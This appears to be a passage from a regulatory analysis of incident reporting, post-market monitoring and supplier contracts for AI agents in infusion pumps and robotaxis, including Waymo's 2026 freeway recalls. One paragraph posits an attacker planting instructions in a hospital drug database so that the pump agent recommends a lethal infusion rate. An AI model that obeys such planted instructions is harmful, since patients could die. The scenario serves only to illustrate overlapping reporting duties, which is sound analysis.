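National totals can hide a local fault. If weekly rejections at one hospital rose from 4 to 8 out of 100 recommendations, the national total would rise only from 200 to 204. The company should therefore also compare hospitals. Some events, such as a recommendation of ten times the correct dose, should trigger action the first time they happen.

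When the danger is serious, the company should restrict the agent without waiting to find the cause. It could switch off advice for one drug, or return every pump to the last approved version. Going back needs no new approval if the existing approval still covers that version, but it brings back any fault that the newer version fixed. The company should copy the weights, prompt, memory and logs before a rollback, which can erase the evidence. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, a provider must inform the authorities before altering a system during an investigation in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause.

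After finding the cause, the company corrects the agent and decides whether the correction needs a new approval. It should also update the safety case with what it has learned. For example, if monitoring shows that sensors slip in 3 per cent of situations rather than the 1 per cent assumed before approval, this hazard alone adds 0.15 percentage points to the failure rate instead of 0.05. The claimed failure rate of 0.1 per cent is then false, even though the agent performs as well as it did in the tests.

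### Who must report, and how soon

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life, following a plan in the technical file. Where relevant, the provider must also study how the system interacts with other AI systems. A medical device maker can build this into the monitoring that device law already requires. Article 73 covers serious incidents, and the table compares both articles with the sector rules.

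| Regime | Who reports | What they report | First deadline | Continuing duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Provider | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Monitoring under a written plan |
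| Medical devices, EU | Maker | Incidents that caused, or might have caused, death or serious harm | 15 days; 10 for death or an unexpected serious decline in health; 2 for a serious public health threat | Trend reports and periodic safety reports |
| Medical devices, US | Maker | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they recur | 30 days; 5 working days if the event requires urgent action | Reports of safety corrections within 10 working days |
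| Cars, UN Regulation 185 | Manufacturer | Critical and significant occurrences | Prompt notice of critical ones, then short-term reports | Periodic reports on trends |
| Cars, US recall rules | Maker of the vehicle or equipment | Safety defects | 5 working days after the maker decides that a defect exists | Quarterly reports on the recall |
| Aviation, EU | Crew, airline and holder of the design approval | Occurrences that endangered an aircraft or people, or could have | 72 hours | First analysis within 30 days; final results normally within three months |

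The AI Act's 15-day reporting deadline has limited relevance to the three agents. For medical devices, Article 73 requires a separate report only when the incident breaches fundamental-rights law, so the pump company would report an injury under device law alone. Article 2(2) exempts the acting versions of the car and aircraft agents from both articles.

Device law and the AI Act also treat near misses differently. If the pump agent recommends ten times the right dose and the nurse notices in time, device law still requires a report, because the error might have killed the patient. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that has led to harm. The device rule is better for agents, since a maker can correct a model after a near miss without waiting for an injury.

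Deadlines also start at different times. The AI Act's deadline can start when the hospital learns of the incident, even if the hospital has not yet told the provider. The American recall deadline starts when the company decides there is a defect. This gives the company some control over the date, although the regulator can argue that it should have decided sooner.

One event can require several reports. Suppose an attacker plants instructions in a European hospital's drug database and copies patient records. The pump agent recommends too high a rate, the nurse accepts it and the patient dies. If EU cybersecurity law covers the hospital, it has 24 hours to send an early warning to the cybersecurity authority. The hospital also has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority that the records were copied. The pump company has up to 10 days to report the death to the medical device authority.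 If the agent's model is powerful enough to count as having systemic risk, its supplier may also have to inform the Commission's AI Office. If investigators then find that the agent systematically gave worse advice to one ethnic group, the pump company may also have to report this under the AI Act.

A shared chronology would help the hospital and the company avoid giving conflicting accounts of which version was running. The company should agree with each hospital beforehand on who keeps the chronology and how quickly the logs must arrive. A single form for all authorities would not help much, because each authority wants different information.

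### Waymo on the freeways

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, went through the whole cycle of alarm, restriction, report and correction in the first half of 2026, and had to start it again in November. No US authority grants type approval to a driving system before it carries passengers. Federal law requires companies to recall unsafe vehicles and equipment, and California also requires a permit for driverless operation.

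According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. A company safety committee began reviewing the events the next day and restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how its operations handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. The driving system had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The committee restricted freeway driving again the following day.

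Waymo's safety board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall on 8 June. According to NHTSA (2026), the company reported the recall on 12 June, within the five-working-day limit. It began installing new software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every car capable of driverless operation by 29 June.

The problem then returned in a similar form. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recall documents list eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), three cars in the Bay Area entered an active construction closure, and another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles found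 that the incursions had continued despite earlier corrective action.

On 11 November the department changed Waymo's permit to bar it from California's freeways (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The order applied only in California, but Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides across the country. It had offered them in five areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

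Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Each appears to cover the entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes and still had no permanent remedy at the end of the month. The other came after a collision at an intersection, where a car had followed a police officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished the software update for this second recall on 6 November, almost two weeks before filing it.

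This sequence shows that the main advantage of the American system is speed. Waymo could narrow the operating conditions overnight and install a correction without waiting for an authority to examine it. After a problem with flooded roads in the spring, it had also tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent fix, according to a letter from NHTSA (2026). Waymo could also act quickly because it owns all its cars. A carmaker that had sold the same system to private owners would have to reach each of them and might have to disable a function they had paid for.

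The drawback is that nobody outside the company has to confirm that a correction works before the cars return. Waymo resumed freeway driving nine days after it began to install the June software. Before that, its cars had entered construction zones on three days in about five weeks. If such days occurred once every two weeks, Waymo would need about six weeks of normal freeway driving without another to show with 95 per cent confidence that the software had reduced them at all. Even six weeks might not have been enough, since the incidents listed in the November recall began 14 weeks after the return.

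A slower return would have exposed fewer people while Waymo gathered this evidence. Waymo could have started with a few cars in daylight, on freeways with no planned roadworks, and expanded only after meeting a target agreed with the regulator. Incident counts are also hard to interpret. One badly marked closure can lead several cars with the same software to make the same error, so the seven incursions on 18 May may be closer to one test of the system than to seven.

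Another of Waymo's corrections is in doubt. Its cars had sometimes stopped for a school bus and then set off while the bus's red lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's software update had worked. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had installed the remedy. Regulators should therefore ask for measurements showing that the fault happens less often, because a record that every car has the new software is little evidence that the update worked.

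Type approval might have caught the freeway fault earlier, because an assessor could have tested the system with cones and closure signs on a track before the first passenger ride. But part of the fault arose when the system prioritized other hazards, and a track test with nothing else on the road would probably have missed it.

### A good average and a new hazard

Waymo says its cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, an 82 per cent reduction (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) gives the distance as 271 million miles. The crash figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 such crashes and that human drivers would have had about 1,026.

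Waymo made this comparison itself, but independent evidence also shows fewer crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 per cent over roughly 50 million miles. The two percentages measure different things because only the company's own figure is limited to crashes with injuries.

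California's finding of an "imminent hazard" is consistent with this record. The 11 closed-lane incidents that autumn caused no collisions, so they do not add to the injury count. If one in 50 such incidents injured somebody, the autumn rate of 11 in 40 days would lead to about two injuries a year. Adding two crashes to the 185 would lower the overall reduction only from 82.0 to 81.8 per cent, even though road workers would face a new danger.

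Averages also combine places where the system performs very differently. In the same insurance study, Waymo's crash rate was lower than human drivers' by 76 per cent in Phoenix and 71 per cent in Los Angeles, but by only 35 per cent in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Waymo's freeway service was also limited to certain areas, so a total mostly from city driving would be weak evidence of how the system handles roadworks on a freeway.

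The average is the right figure for deciding whether robotaxis should be on the roads at all, but the closed-lane incidents matter more for deciding where they may drive this month. If California had taken every Waymo car off the road, people would have made many of those journeys with human drivers, and more of them would probably have been hurt. The department barred the cars from the dangerous setting and left the city service running, which fits both sets of evidence. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the restriction stays until Waymo corrects the problems.

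The pump company should expect the same argument. It may be able to show that wards using its agent have fewer dangerous falls in blood pressure overall, even though the agent mishandles one drug in patients with kidney failure. The overall improvement would be a reason to keep the pump in use, but the company would still have to switch off the agent's advice for that drug.

### Who answers for the model

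Waymo develops its own driving system and runs its own fleet, so it is fairly clear who must correct a fault. For the pump, the work is divided among the model supplier, the pump manufacturer and the hospital. Nannini and colleagues point out that EU law gives each role separate duties, although one company can hold more than one role.

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a maker that sells a Section A product under its own name with a high-risk agent as a safety component is the agent's provider, even if another firm built the agent. The pump company therefore answers to the authorities for the whole agent, including a model it may never have inspected. The role passes to anyone else who puts their own name on the system, substantially modifies it or changes its purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then give the new one the necessary information and reasonable technical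 access, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

For its part, the hospital must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the agent, keep the logs it controls for at least six months and tell the provider about serious incidents. If it has reason to think that using the agent as instructed creates a risk, it must stop using the agent and inform the provider and the authority.

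Article 25(4) leaves the details of the written agreement with the model's supplier to the two companies, and a small pump maker may have little bargaining power against a large AI developer. It should try to get at least:

- a named model version that the supplier will not alter, including its safety filters and default settings
- long notice before the supplier retires that version, and continued access to it for comparison tests
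- permission to test the model, including with adversarial inputs, and to show the results to the notified body
- logs and technical answers within two days of an incident, because the maker may have only 10 days to report a death
- prompt warning when another customer finds a fault that could affect the pump
- a duty to preserve evidence and cooperate with investigators

The warning should go to a named person, because a line in the supplier's online release notes would be easy to miss. Ferrario and Hatherley observe that information about an update can fail to reach the people who need it, for instance because it is buried in technical documents or spread across departments.

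Car and aircraft makers need these terms even more, because their acting agents are exempt from Article 25. They have to rely on sector rules about managing suppliers and on whatever documents EU law requires general-purpose model suppliers to give their customers.

Product liability gives the supplier some reason to cooperate, but only after somebody has been hurt. The EU's new directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. An injured patient can claim against the maker and also against the supplier of any defective component. A hosted model that the pump depends on would probably count as a component.

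A remotely hosted model is the weakest point in this chain because the maker cannot do several parts of the in-service routine without the supplier's help. The maker cannot copy the weights before an investigation, restore an old version that the supplier has deleted, or keep the model running when the supplier has to withdraw it. If the agent starts to give different advice, the maker may be unable to tell whether the model, its filters or the patients have changed.

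### Nineteen days without a model

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A product that relied on either model would have been without it for 19 days, or about 456 hours, whereas an ordinary 99.9 per cent availability commitment allows less than nine hours of downtime a year.

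If the advisory pump agent had used one of those models, version pinning (sending every request to the same named version) would have protected the company from a silent replacement, but not from a withdrawal. Pinning would still have been useful on 1 July, because the company could have requested the exact version it had tested. The company should then have rerun a set of safety tests before reconnecting the pumps, in case the supplier had changed the filters around the model in the meantime.

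A notice period would have helped even less. A supplier that promises a year's warning before retiring an old model still cannot promise any warning of a government order. The pump itself therefore has to detect when the model becomes unavailable. It should also check which version is responding, since a supplier's system might redirect requests to another model, and using an unapproved model could be more dangerous than having no model at all.

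A fallback model would have kept the agent working, provided the notified body had examined it in the first assessment. If the company looked for a replacement only after 12 June, it would probably need a new approval, and the original model would be back before the assessment had properly begun. The fallback also needs its own evidence, so a claim that requires 3,000 clean trials for the main model requires another 3,000 for the fallback. The company should avoid two models that the same order could remove. Using two American suppliers may offer little protection against American export controls. A smaller model inside the pump would keep working without a connection.

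If the fallback also fails, the pump needs a safe reduced mode in which it would continue at the last rate a nurse approved, keep its dose limits and conventional alarms, and show clearly that the agent was off. Nurses would then set the rates themselves. A self-driving car's fallback controller would likewise have to run on board. The approval should cover the fallback and the reduced mode from the start, so switching to them does not count as a change to the product.

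The hospital also has to test the reduced mode with its own staff. After two years with the agent, some nurses may never have set a rate without its advice. The hospital could switch the agent off for one planned shift every few months and record how long the nurses take to set rates and how many corrections a senior colleague makes. If they struggle during a quiet shift, the ward needs more training or extra staff on call before it can cope with 19 days in reduced mode.
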